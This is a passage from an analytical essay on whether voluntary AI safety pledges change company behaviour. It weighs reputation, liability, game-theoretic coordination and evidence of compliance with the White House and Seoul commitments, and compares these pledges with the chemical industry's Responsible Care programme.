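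The requirements for still more capable models were so hard to meet that they did some harm. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down unilaterally, so Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. But if a promise is too hard to keep, the pressure to avoid triggering it can bias the assessment, and outsiders might see only a reassuring test result.

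All of this is testimony from people with a stake in the policy, given while they were defending a decision to loosen it. The account is more believable than a press release because Karnofsky readily lists failures and doubts whether the classifiers were worth all the effort, but it can't show what Anthropic would have done without the policy.

This was also one company's promise, and the case for shared pledges depends on the same thing happening at companies that would not have written a policy by themselves. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, before the Seoul summit. A company that wrote one only because of Seoul presumably had to put somebody in charge of it, and that person can now bring the document to a launch meeting, though the others there may not listen.

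### Courts, regulators and legislators

The law can attach a sanction to a pledge that contains none. Under the American law of negligence, a company that fails to take reasonable care may have to compensate the people it injures. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that this already applies to AI developers, and that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A voluntary practice could become a legal standard of care like this:

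1. Several developers promise to test new models for their ability to help with cyberattacks.
2. Most of them do it, experts approve, and the tests become normal practice in the industry.
3. Another developer skips the tests and releases a model that a criminal uses to write a destructive computer worm.
4. A victim sues and points to the industry's practice as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.
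5. A jury decides whether the developer took reasonable care, and the developer may have to pay.

The developer that skipped the tests may never have signed the pledge, which matters both to victims and to anyone measuring whether the pledge worked. If a pledge raises the standard for the whole industry, non-signers improve too, so comparing them with signers will understate the pledge's effect.

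The text of a pledge can also help the victim show that the harm was foreseeable, which matters because companies usually owe nothing for harms they could not have foreseen. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that AI companies' own acknowledgement of misuse risks makes such misuse look foreseeable. For example, a company that has signed a statement about AI and biological weapons will struggle to claim that it never considered the risk.

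The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* reports that courts already use voluntary frameworks, such as the AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, to define the standard of care. The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights expects courts to draw on companies' internal policies too. But *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that American courts have only recently begun to hear the first large group of injury suits over general-purpose models. It's therefore too early to know how much a broken safety pledge would count in such a suit.

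The threat of liability is weakest for the disasters that most worry the people who wrote the pledges. A victim has to trace the harm to a particular developer's carelessness, which may take years, and no company can pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan adds that fear of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This fear might also discourage them from making promises precise enough to be cited in a lawsuit.

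The Federal Trade Commission has already used consumer-deception law against broken privacy promises, and that law does not require proof of injury. If a developer advertised that outsiders test every model and then skipped the tests, the commission would have a fairly simple case, provided the claim mattered to customers. The case would be much weaker if the developer had openly withdrawn the promise first.

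Legislators can also copy a pledge into statute, as some have done with the duty to publish a safety framework. Karnofsky has found that policymakers are much more willing to require something companies already do than something nobody has tried. Wildeford compares this with aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily and regulators later built on them. This is the best answer to the charge that pledges forestall law, because a working pledge shows legislators that the practice is feasible. But Karnofsky also says that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause, so legislators have mostly copied paperwork requirements so far.

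### What this view predicts for a crisis

Signers can break some promises without disproving this view. If the burden of keeping a promise jumps from 2 to 20, adding 4 to the reputational loss from breaking it won't be enough to make a company keep it. But the view predicts that signers will hold out longer than similar companies that never signed and face the same pressure. Von Stein's account predicts otherwise, because it holds that a commitment has little power of its own once the conditions that led a state to sign have changed. A crisis changes those conditions, so it is a good way to test the two views against each other.

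The effect should be strongest for new practices, since Article VIII mattered most when a country had only recently opened up. It should also depend heavily on what other signers do. Simmons found that countries were much more likely to break Article VIII when others in their region were breaking it, even after controlling for several economic pressures. When many countries impose restrictions at once, investors tend to assume there is a real emergency, and they can't easily punish everybody.

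A pledge among AI companies could look solid and then collapse quickly. Suppose five companies have signed, and the first to break the pledge would lose 10 points of reputation. Each breach makes the next one less shameful, so the loss falls by 2 points each time.

| Company | Cost of keeping the promise | Reputational loss if it breaks next | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 11 | 10 | It breaks the promise. |
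| B | 9 | 8 | It breaks the promise. |
| C | 7 | 6 | It breaks the promise. |
| D | 5 | 4 | It breaks the promise. |
| E | 3 | 2 | It breaks the promise. |

If keeping the pledge had cost company A 9 instead of 11, all five companies would have kept it. The pledge constrained the other four until company A broke it. Someone who looked only after the collapse would probably conclude, wrongly, that the pledge had never had any effect.

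Companies with a reputation for caution should be among the last to break a pledge under pressure. Simmons found that moving from a low to a high domestic rule-of-law score cut a country's chance of violating Article VIII by 45 percentage points, and suggested that governments known for keeping rules have more to lose. But a cautious company might have behaved the same way without a pledge.

Internal records may therefore reveal more about a pledge's influence than the final decision does. If pledges affect behavior, emails and minutes from a crisis should show safety staff citing the promise, managers looking for ways to keep part of it, and lawyers asking about the consequences of a breach. A promise made only for display may not come up at all.

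## The view that showing unity is useful in itself

A company that would gladly slow down if its rivals did may keep going because it expects them to keep going. It would slow down without the threat of penalties if it had evidence that they would too. People who think showing unity is useful in itself believe a joint pledge can provide that evidence even if it is not binding.

### When it pays to pause

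A game that Aumann (1990) discussed in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* illustrates the argument. Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to pause work on a risky model or continue. Higher numbers are better for the company that receives them.

| | B pauses | B continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| A continues | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

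Both companies do best if both pause. But a company that pauses alone gets nothing, while a company that continues gets at least 7 whatever its rival does.

Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will pause. Pausing is worth 9*p* to A on average, and continuing is worth 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 7 + *p*. Pausing is at least as good when

9*p* ≥ 7 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 7/8

So A has to be 87.5% sure of B before it pauses, even though a joint pause is the best outcome for everyone.

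A pledge matters if it raises a company's confidence in the other above the level at which it would pause. If the pledge makes A 90% sure that B will also pause, instead of 80%, A pauses when it would otherwise have continued. If it raises A's confidence from 30% to 70%, A still continues, even though its view of B has changed a great deal. A company that was already 90% sure would have paused without the pledge.

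The pledge that makes A 90% sure B will pause, rather than 80%, is a constraint by the strict definition because it changes what A does, even though nobody is holding A to it. A pauses because pausing has become the better choice. In the earlier rule about costs and reputation, the pledge has reduced *c*, the cost of keeping the promise, because A loses 7 by pausing if B continues but gains 1 if B pauses too.

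More signers make this harder. Six companies signed the 2026 accord. If a single company that continues can ruin a pause for the rest, each has to be 87.5% sure that all five others will pause. Being 95% sure of each isn't enough if they decide independently, because the chance that all five pause is then only 77%. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, since the same public event can sway all of them.

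The required confidence also depends on the payoffs:

| Situation | Payoff from pausing alone | Payoff from continuing alone | How sure a company must be of its rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original game | 0 | 8 | 87.5% |
| Pausing alone does less damage | 5 | 8 | 67% |
| Continuing alone is nearly as good as a joint pause | 0 | 8.9 | 99% |
| Continuing alone is better than a joint pause | 0 | 10 | No belief is enough |

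The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whether or not the other pauses. A crisis could put the signers in this situation if, for example, a company could permanently take the customers of any rival that paused. Much of the disagreement about whether shows of unity help comes from disagreement about which row describes AI developers' situation.

### Why the display has to be public

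Suppose a minister privately phones A to say that B is willing to pause if A does. A still doesn't know whether B has heard the same about A. If B hasn't, B will continue, and A is better off continuing too. A second call, to B, would help only if A learned of it and B knew that A had.

A public show of unity can provide what game theorists call common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) argues that public ceremonies help groups act together by creating common knowledge. People sitting in an inward-facing circle, for example, can see that everyone else is paying attention. A joint signing in front of cameras has much the same effect, because no signer can later suppose that another was unaware of the commitment.

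Some evidence from outside AI supports this view. Chwe (2015), in *Elevating Common Knowledge*, recounts political scientist Gerry Mackie's explanation of how footbinding ended in China. A family that stopped alone would have had trouble finding its daughter a husband. Reform societies got their members to pledge publicly that they wouldn't bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, and a custom more than a thousand years old ended in a generation. The case is encouraging, but the pledge did more than display agreement. The promise about sons gave daughters with unbound feet someone to marry, which made it easier for families to stop.

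Chwe also describes Eric Arias's study of a village in Oaxaca, Mexico, which comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity. An audio soap opera against domestic violence had no significant effect on people who heard it at home on a CD player, but it changed attitudes when villagers heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. The study covered only one village and measured attitudes, which are easier to change than conduct.

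### Whether anyone should believe the promise

Aumann objected that A learns nothing from B's promise to pause, because B wants A to pause and would make the promise whatever it intended to do. If B plans to pause, it gets 9 instead of 0 when A pauses too. If B plans to continue, it still gets 8 instead of 7 when A pauses.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe two tests for a statement of intent. It is "self-committing" if the speaker would want to carry it out once others believed it. It is "self-signaling" if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. B's promise passes the first test because B does best by pausing if A pauses. It fails the second because, as Aumann argued, B wants A to believe the promise even when it is false. The promise would fail both tests in a prisoner's dilemma.

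Farrell and Rabin accept the force of the objection, but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the players coordinate. People normally start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to mislead. An invitation to fix prices has the same weakness as B's promise, because a firm would like its rival to cut output whether or not it plans to cut its own. Antitrust law discourages such talk anyway, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments and common sense generally support the law.

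The liar in Aumann's argument also has an odd motive, because B has a reason to break its promise only if it doubts that A will believe it. If B is confident that A believes the promise, B loses a point by lying, since it gets 8 by continuing and could have had 9. Mistrust is therefore a bigger problem in this game than the temptation to deceive, and a convincing show of unity might remove that mistrust.

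Two sets of experiments tested this, with very different results. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), 160 volunteers in Manchester played for money over ten rounds, with a new partner each round. In the sessions with messages, both players announced their intentions by computer before choosing. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) used similar games in Barcelona, but only one player in each pair sent a message, on paper. "Cooperating" below means choosing the option that corresponds to a pause.

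| Game | Both cooperated, no messages | Both cooperated, with messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clark and colleagues, game where Aumann's objection doesn't apply | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, game where it applies | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, Aumann's own payoffs | 17% | 86% |
| Charness, sender chooses an action before writing the message | 13% | 38% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | Not tested | 2% |

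The Manchester results support Aumann. In the game where the objection applies, when both players had promised to cooperate, both did so only 32 times out of 130. Messages also raised the share of games in which only one player cooperated from 27% to 47%, leaving one player with nothing in each of those games. If companies half believe each other's pledges, the more trusting ones could end up worse off than if nobody had signed.

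The Barcelona results support Farrell and Rabin. With Aumann's payoffs, players who promised to cooperate did so 79 times out of 89 (89%), just above the 87.5% at which believing them becomes the better choice. Charness then tried the Manchester payoffs with a single written message, and both players cooperated in 84% of games, so the payoffs alone can't explain the gap. Charness reached no firm conclusion about what does. Two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, or people may take paper more seriously than a screen. The students in Barcelona may also have expected more cooperation from each other.

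The result about timing may be the most useful one for AI pledges. Messages did much less good when everyone knew that senders had already made their choice. A company that signs a pledge after paying for its next training run is in a similar position, and its rivals have good reason to discount the signature. The prisoner's dilemma result is even less encouraging, since 79% of senders promised to cooperate and almost none of them did.

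These players knew exactly what their partners stood to gain, whereas a company may suspect that its rival would race no matter what. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study a version of this problem in which two players decide whether to acquire weapons. Each almost certainly prefers that neither does, but there is a small chance that the other always prefers to arm. That small chance can make an arms race certain if the players don't talk, but Baliga and Sjöström prove that talking can bring the probability of a race close to zero if players who always want to arm are rare enough. This is probably the best theoretical support for displays of unity, but it would be weak support in an industry where everyone could name a company determined to race.

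### Outsiders who want to split a coalition

Signers also show their unity to outsiders who might want to set them against each other. Suppose a government wants a safeguard removed and could give the work to any of four AI companies, so it needs only one to agree. If it thinks each company has a 20% chance of giving in, it has a 59% chance of finding at least one that will. If a joint statement convinces it that each company's chance is only 5%, its chance of finding one falls to about 19%. If the government values success at 10 and the harm to itself from a public fight at 3, its expected gain falls from 5.9 to 1.9, which is less than the harm, so it no longer has a reason to start the fight. Employees who signed a 2026 letter against letting AI companies be divided were relying on this kind of reasoning.

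The companies in this example might all have given in under pressure, but nobody finds out. Such a pledge works by preventing a test in a crisis. Its success is therefore very hard to document, because a coalition that nobody has split may have deterred its opponents or may never have had any.

States have a similar reason to put alliances in writing, even with partners they would probably help anyway. *Alliances, Credibility, and Peacetime Costs* (Morrow, 1994) models an alliance as a signal of intentions. In the model, an alliance makes its members better able to fight together but also burdens them in peacetime. The burden makes the signal more credible, because a state that didn't intend to fight would be less willing to bear it. Even so, many allies don't honor their promise when war comes.

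Signing an AI pledge requires almost nothing of the signers and doesn't prepare them to act together. A pledge that came with shared testing or a common incident-reporting system would be more like an alliance in both respects, and outsiders would have more reason to take it seriously.

Outsiders would also look at who had signed. Wolford, in *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, finds that coalitions of states with similar preferences tend to keep cooperating longer after winning a war. Outsiders judge a coalition's durability partly by what its members have shown they want. A pledge that unites companies with openly different views on regulation may look impressive because it is broad, but an opponent can see from those differences which disagreements to exploit.

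### What unity costs

Holding a coalition together can weaken its message. *Showing Restraint, Signaling Resolve* (Wolford 2014) describes a coalition leader that wants to convince an opponent it will fight, but also needs a partner that will leave if the war looks too expensive. To keep the partner, as Wolford explains in *Weak Threats Outweigh Strong Allies*, the leader might prepare a bombing campaign when only preparations for an invasion would have been convincing. The opponent doesn't believe the threat and refuses to give way, which leads to a war the leader could have avoided by acting alone.

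This tends to happen against weak opponents. Against strong ones, the partner can make war less likely, because the leader's need for the partner's help discourages bluffing. So partners don't always make a coalition less effective.

The leader of a group of AI companies might be willing to announce exactly when it would stop training, while its partners will only sign a promise to "take appropriate steps". If it signs their text and doesn't state its own limits, a government or a rival can't tell whether any of them would really stop. The weaker text might then invite the pressure the companies had hoped to prevent.

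Some vagueness can make a statement easier to believe, though. Farrell and Rabin describe a model in which a worker wants her employer to think she is slightly more able than she is. The employer can't trust a precise claim, because she would inflate it. But it may be able to trust a rough one, because claiming the next category up would get her a job she couldn't do. A company might similarly want to look a little more cautious than it is, but not so cautious that investors expect it to stop work. A broad statement from that company could be informative when an exact one wouldn't be, but only if the company's interests are close enough to its audience's.

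Hidden disagreement is a worse problem because it can defeat the purpose of the display. Suppose A and B both sincerely promise to "pause". A stops training, while B stops releasing models but keeps training. Each was right to be 90% sure that the other would keep its promise, yet A still ends up pausing alone. Chwe notes that common knowledge requires people to know both that others received a message and how they understood it. A ceremony can make the words of a pledge common knowledge while the signers still interpret them differently. A signer that notices the difference also has a reason not to mention it, since arguing over definitions would spoil the show of unity.

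### Three questions that divide the views

The first question is whether signing a pledge changes how a company acts. People who see pledges mainly as display think it hardly does, while people who trust reputation to hold companies to their pledges expect signers to behave better than similar companies that never signed. If unity works by changing expectations, its biggest effect may be on an outsider who decides not to apply pressure, and comparing signers with non-signers would not show that effect.

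A second question is whether commitments survive when keeping them would hurt the signers. The first two views differ mainly on how long signers will keep them. On the argument from expectations, the answer depends on the kind of crisis. An accident that frightens every developer makes continuing less attractive and a joint pause easier. A breakthrough that would make a fortune for whoever continues alone can create a prisoner's dilemma, in which no show of unity will help.

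The views also disagree about whether better design would help. It can't do much if companies choose weak texts on purpose, but clear standards and outside monitoring should help if reputation matters. If expectations matter most, signers need a way to check on each other and some protection if they pause alone. An escape clause could let a company resume work as soon as it saw a rival continue. If that raised the payoff from pausing alone from 0 to 5, a company would need to be only 67% sure that its rival would pause, instead of 87.5%. Charness's experiments give some reason to doubt that this would work, since a change of exactly this size made no significant difference to how often people cooperated. A company that wants to leave could also use the clause as an excuse by saying it thought a rival had already resumed.

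## Whether signers of AI pledges did anything they would not have done anyway

Nobody has measured what AI companies would have done without the pledges they signed. Researchers have instead checked whether companies can show that they kept their promises. If, for example, a company that had shown no interest in outside testing started it soon after promising to, while similar companies that hadn't signed did none, that would be evidence that the pledge changed its behavior.

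### The White House promises at the end of 2024

The most thorough check so far covers the promises companies made to the White House in 2023. Wang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using wording from the original text, and applied them to each of the 16 signers. A company earned a point only if its own documents, public by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on about three quarters of them. The whole team decided the rest through discussion.

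The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only in July 2024 and so had just five months to produce evidence. The averages for the eight promises varied even more than most of the companies did:

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half of the companies made no such models and got full marks. |
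| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do. |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. |
| Share information on risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with government. |
| Red-team models | 35% | Seven companies showed that their own staff did this. |
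| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero. |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67%. |

Wang and colleagues give two averages for the protection of model weights because they treat Palantir inconsistently. They give Palantir zero in their summary, where the average is 17%, and full marks in their detailed results, where it is 23%. The watermarking score is inflated because eight of the companies had nothing to watermark. Without the watermarking promise, the overall average falls from 53% to about 47%.

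A zero in this study means the researchers found no public proof. Only one of the eight promises required publishing anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it. It might guard its model weights very well and have good security reasons not to explain how. The low score for protecting weights is therefore weak evidence that the weights are badly protected.

A point can also be misleading, because Wang and colleagues gave one for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something contradictory. They did this because the White House text never defined what would be enough. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

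The study can't show whether the pledges changed what companies did or whether the companies that signed were already inclined to act that way, because it scored no companies that hadn't signed. Wang and colleagues also searched for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, but the first companies signed in July of that year, so companies may have earned some points for things they did before they signed. They earned other points for things they would have done anyway. For example, all 16 earned the point for telling people what their models can do, which a company has to do if it wants to sell a model.

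### Who published a framework after Seoul

The main Seoul promise is easier to check because it required companies to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. A company that had not published one by then had broken its promise, whatever it was doing in private.

A list that METR published on 8 February 2025, two days before the summit opened, included eight companies with a published policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the twelve of the twenty signers that had published one by December 2025, and the eight that had not:

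| What the signer had published | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| A different kind of document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance) and Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

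*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts eight signers that did not keep the promise, which matches this list if IBM and Samsung count as failures. The eight include all three Chinese signers (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu).

At least two of the eight, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has outside experts grade nine AI companies. The index doesn't cover the other six of the eight.

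Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before they signed at Seoul, so the pledge can have produced at most nine of the twelve. It probably did produce some of those nine. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025. The Seoul deadline explains the cluster around the Paris summit better than legal duties do, because the European Union's code of practice, which calls for a similar document, came out in July 2025 and California's SB 53 became law that September. Companies could see the European rules coming, so the law may have played some part. Still, this cluster in early 2025 is probably the best public evidence that an AI pledge changed what its signers did.

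### What the frameworks promise

A company can easily publish a framework that promises very little, so the count of twelve may overstate what the Seoul pledge achieved. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%, G42's at 24%, Meta's at 21% and Google DeepMind's at 20%. The other seven scored 18% or less, and Cohere's was lowest at 8%.

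These scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately high. Aviation had decades to develop its practices, and Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which is a reason for caution about the company's third place.

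The frameworks' vague wording matters more here than their scores, because Stelling and colleagues found that it often prevents outsiders from determining whether a company has kept a commitment. Under Google DeepMind's framework, for example, safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary" after a model's release. The company would comply whether it updated them every week or never, so researchers cannot use its behaviour to tell whether the promise changed anything.

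The texts also keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Publishing old versions is good practice, and some revisions are surely improvements. But an outsider checking whether Anthropic kept a promise at a particular launch has to work out which version applied and whether the company had loosened the promise shortly before.

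Companies could let independent auditors settle such questions, but few have. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and none included a promise that outside evaluators could publish their findings without interference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are no standardized external audits of whether developers follow their frameworks. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented most of its framework, but the Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies tell it.

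### Late and missing safety reports

When a company releases a model, it often publishes a model card or system card, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. Three disputes from 2025 show what happens when this report is late or never published.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. The company told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published one about three weeks after the release.

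In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and therefore didn't need a separate one.

xAI released Grok 4 that July without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August. Its framework changed that month too. An earlier draft had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on tests of hacking ability. The final version contained no such limits.

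Google and OpenAI both defended themselves by arguing about what they had promised, which is an example of latent disagreement. The July 2023 White House text covers models more powerful than the "current industry frontier" and lists GPT-4 as part of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the promise to publish a report probably covered GPT-4.1. But OpenAI was already selling stronger models when it released GPT-4.1, so the promise didn't cover it if "current" means the day of a model's release. The signers didn't have to choose between these readings in 2023, and OpenAI could later choose the one that suited it.

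These cases give a little support to the view that pledges work through reputation. Critics had a public promise to quote, and Google and xAI each published a report within weeks. OpenAI, however, held its position, Google said it had always meant to publish its report, and xAI may have been working on its own all along.

### Careful companies or effective pledges

Large companies and early signers did best on the White House promises. In the scores that Wang and colleagues compiled, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September.

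Both explanations predict that early signers and Forum members would show more evidence of keeping their pledges. If the pledges changed what companies did, early signers had more time to change, and Forum members had peers at rival companies watching them and technical reports that explained how to comply. If the difference comes from selection, the companies that already had red teams and policy staff were the quickest to sign and the most likely to join a safety forum. Wang and colleagues lean toward selection. Because early and later signers all had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices fitted the promises better.

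The early signers' advantage is also mostly an advantage of Forum members, since the seven companies that signed in July 2023 included all six members of the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed in September. One company is weak evidence, but its score doesn't suggest that signing early helped by itself.

Some differences between companies predate the Seoul pledge, so the pledge can't have created them. In 2023, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge scored companies' safety policies and gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. After the pledge, SaferAI put the two in the same order, at 34% and 18%. The two scales are too different to compare the scores directly.

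The 2026 index permits a small comparison with companies that stayed out, since it grades seven Seoul signers and two non-signers. Its scores run from 0 to 4.3. The seven signers average 1.45, more than twice the 0.67 of the non-signers. But the gap nearly disappears without the three signers that already had frameworks:

| Group | Companies | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed at Seoul, had a framework before | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 2.32 |
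| Signed, had no framework before | Meta, Z.ai, xAI, Mistral | 0.80 |
| Did not sign | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | 0.67 |

Z.ai signed and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud, also Chinese, didn't sign and scored 0.87. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the European code of practice, and came last of the nine. Meta refused to sign the European code and rose from sixth place to fourth.

This is what we would expect if the companies that signed were mostly those already inclined to do what they pledged, and signing changed their behavior little, though nine companies are far too few to be sure. The index also gives some credit for signing the Seoul commitments, which slightly inflates the signers' scores. But the pledge may have kept the three leaders from slipping back, an effect that would not show up in the comparison.

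The non-signers are also an imperfect comparison group. Zhang and colleagues report that Alibaba and DeepSeek both signed a Chinese industry pledge in December 2024 to assess models for safety before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication without publishing the results, so its poor grade may partly reflect secrecy. Zhang and colleagues also cite a survey by the organization Concordia AI in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

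Pledges are most likely to change behaviour that requires companies to cooperate. A developer that finds a serious flaw in its own model has little reason to tell its rivals unless it expects them to do the same. In 2023, the signers of the White House commitments promised to work toward sharing such information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, later signed an agreement to share details of vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had successfully shared such information. The Forum didn't name the companies or describe any incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether members warn each other regularly or have only exchanged a few messages. Still, it is hard to argue that each company would have cooperated in this way without a pledge.

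### A study that could tell them apart

The political scientists who disagreed about the IMF's Article VIII had three decades of data on more than a hundred countries, while researchers studying AI pledges have a few years of data on about twenty companies. With a sample that small, they would need a better research design.

Researchers could start by recording when each company, whether or not it signed, first hired outside testers or began to reward people who reported flaws, and then look for a jump in these practices after signing. Companies that sign may be improving faster in any case, so the researchers would also track similar safety practices that the pledge doesn't mention. The promised practices should spread faster than the others if the pledge matters, and at about the same rate if companies are just becoming more careful.

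Suppose researchers found these shares of companies following each kind of practice (the numbers are invented):

| Companies and practices | Before the pledge | After the pledge | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signers, promised practices | 40% | 70% | +30 |
| Signers, other practices | 40% | 60% | +20 |
| Non-signers, promised practices | 20% | 35% | +15 |
| Non-signers, other practices | 20% | 30% | +10 |

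Among signers, the promised practices gained 10 points more than the others. But they also gained 5 points more among non-signers, perhaps because they were getting cheaper for everyone. The estimated effect of the pledge is therefore

(30 − 20) − (15 − 10) = 5 points

Someone who compared signers with non-signers only after the pledge would see 70% against 35% and might credit the pledge with the whole 35-point difference. The 5-point estimate would be too low if non-signers copied the promised practices because of the pledge, and too high if signers filled the pledge with things they already planned to do. The latter is quite likely, since companies help write these texts.

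A lottery could help separate the effect of a pledge from a company's willingness to sign it. The organizers could get every company to accept the same six promises, then draw lots to decide which three each company must carry out in the first year and which three in the second. Because each company would have signed all six, willingness to sign couldn't explain faster progress on the first three. With a dozen companies the result would still be rough, and a company might find it easier to start all six at once. Politicians would probably also hate to announce a safety agreement whose terms depended on a draw.

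A more practical version builds on a recommendation by Wang and colleagues that companies report, about six months after signing, what they did for each promise and especially whether they changed course. A company could easily exaggerate in such a report. Exaggerating would be harder if the company had given its safety plans to an independent auditor before signing, because the auditor would have a written record of roughly what it meant to do without the pledge. A company that wanted the pledge to look effective might understate its plans, so the auditor should also ask for budgets and hiring approvals.

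## What industry coalitions did when their pledges became costly

AI companies began making joint safety promises only in 2023, and most of those promises have been easy to keep. Chemical companies, banks and other large employers have made similar promises, some of which later became hard to keep.

When a company abandons a pledge under pressure, the pledge may have been constraining it or may never have affected it. Suppose two banks would each lend coal companies $100 million a year without a pledge. Both sign a pledge to reduce such lending, but only bank A does so, cutting its lending to $70 million. When politicians attack the pledge, both banks withdraw, and both lend $100 million the next year. The two withdrawals look identical in the newspapers, and only the lending figures from before the crisis show that it removed a working constraint at bank A alone.

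The three cases below are well known partly because they disappointed people, so they can't show how often industry pledges fail. Some industry schemes have held up well.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public blamed the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which the share of people with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care program and made it a condition of membership.

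Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which set out more than 100 management practices but didn't specify what results a company should get. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste, but it decided by how much, and King and Lenox note that it could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

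About 130 of the 1,500 chemical firms that King and Lenox studied belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 did by 1996. Large, well-known firms that did most of their business in chemicals were especially likely to join, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Firms that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to join, whereas the AI developers that signed pledges seem to have been more careful than the rest to begin with.

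This pledge came after the crisis, so it became harder to keep only gradually, as the association started to check on members. At first members had no deadline, and only a hired consultant knew how each one was doing, according to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*. In 1996 the association's board told members to adopt every practice by the end of 1999, and it began naming laggards to one of its committees. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure. The association says it has never expelled anyone, and one board member described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law gave it a reason for restraint, because competitors can get into legal trouble for jointly punishing one of their own.

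#### Did members pollute less?

American factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the government since 1987. King and Lenox used these reports for 3,606 facilities up to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

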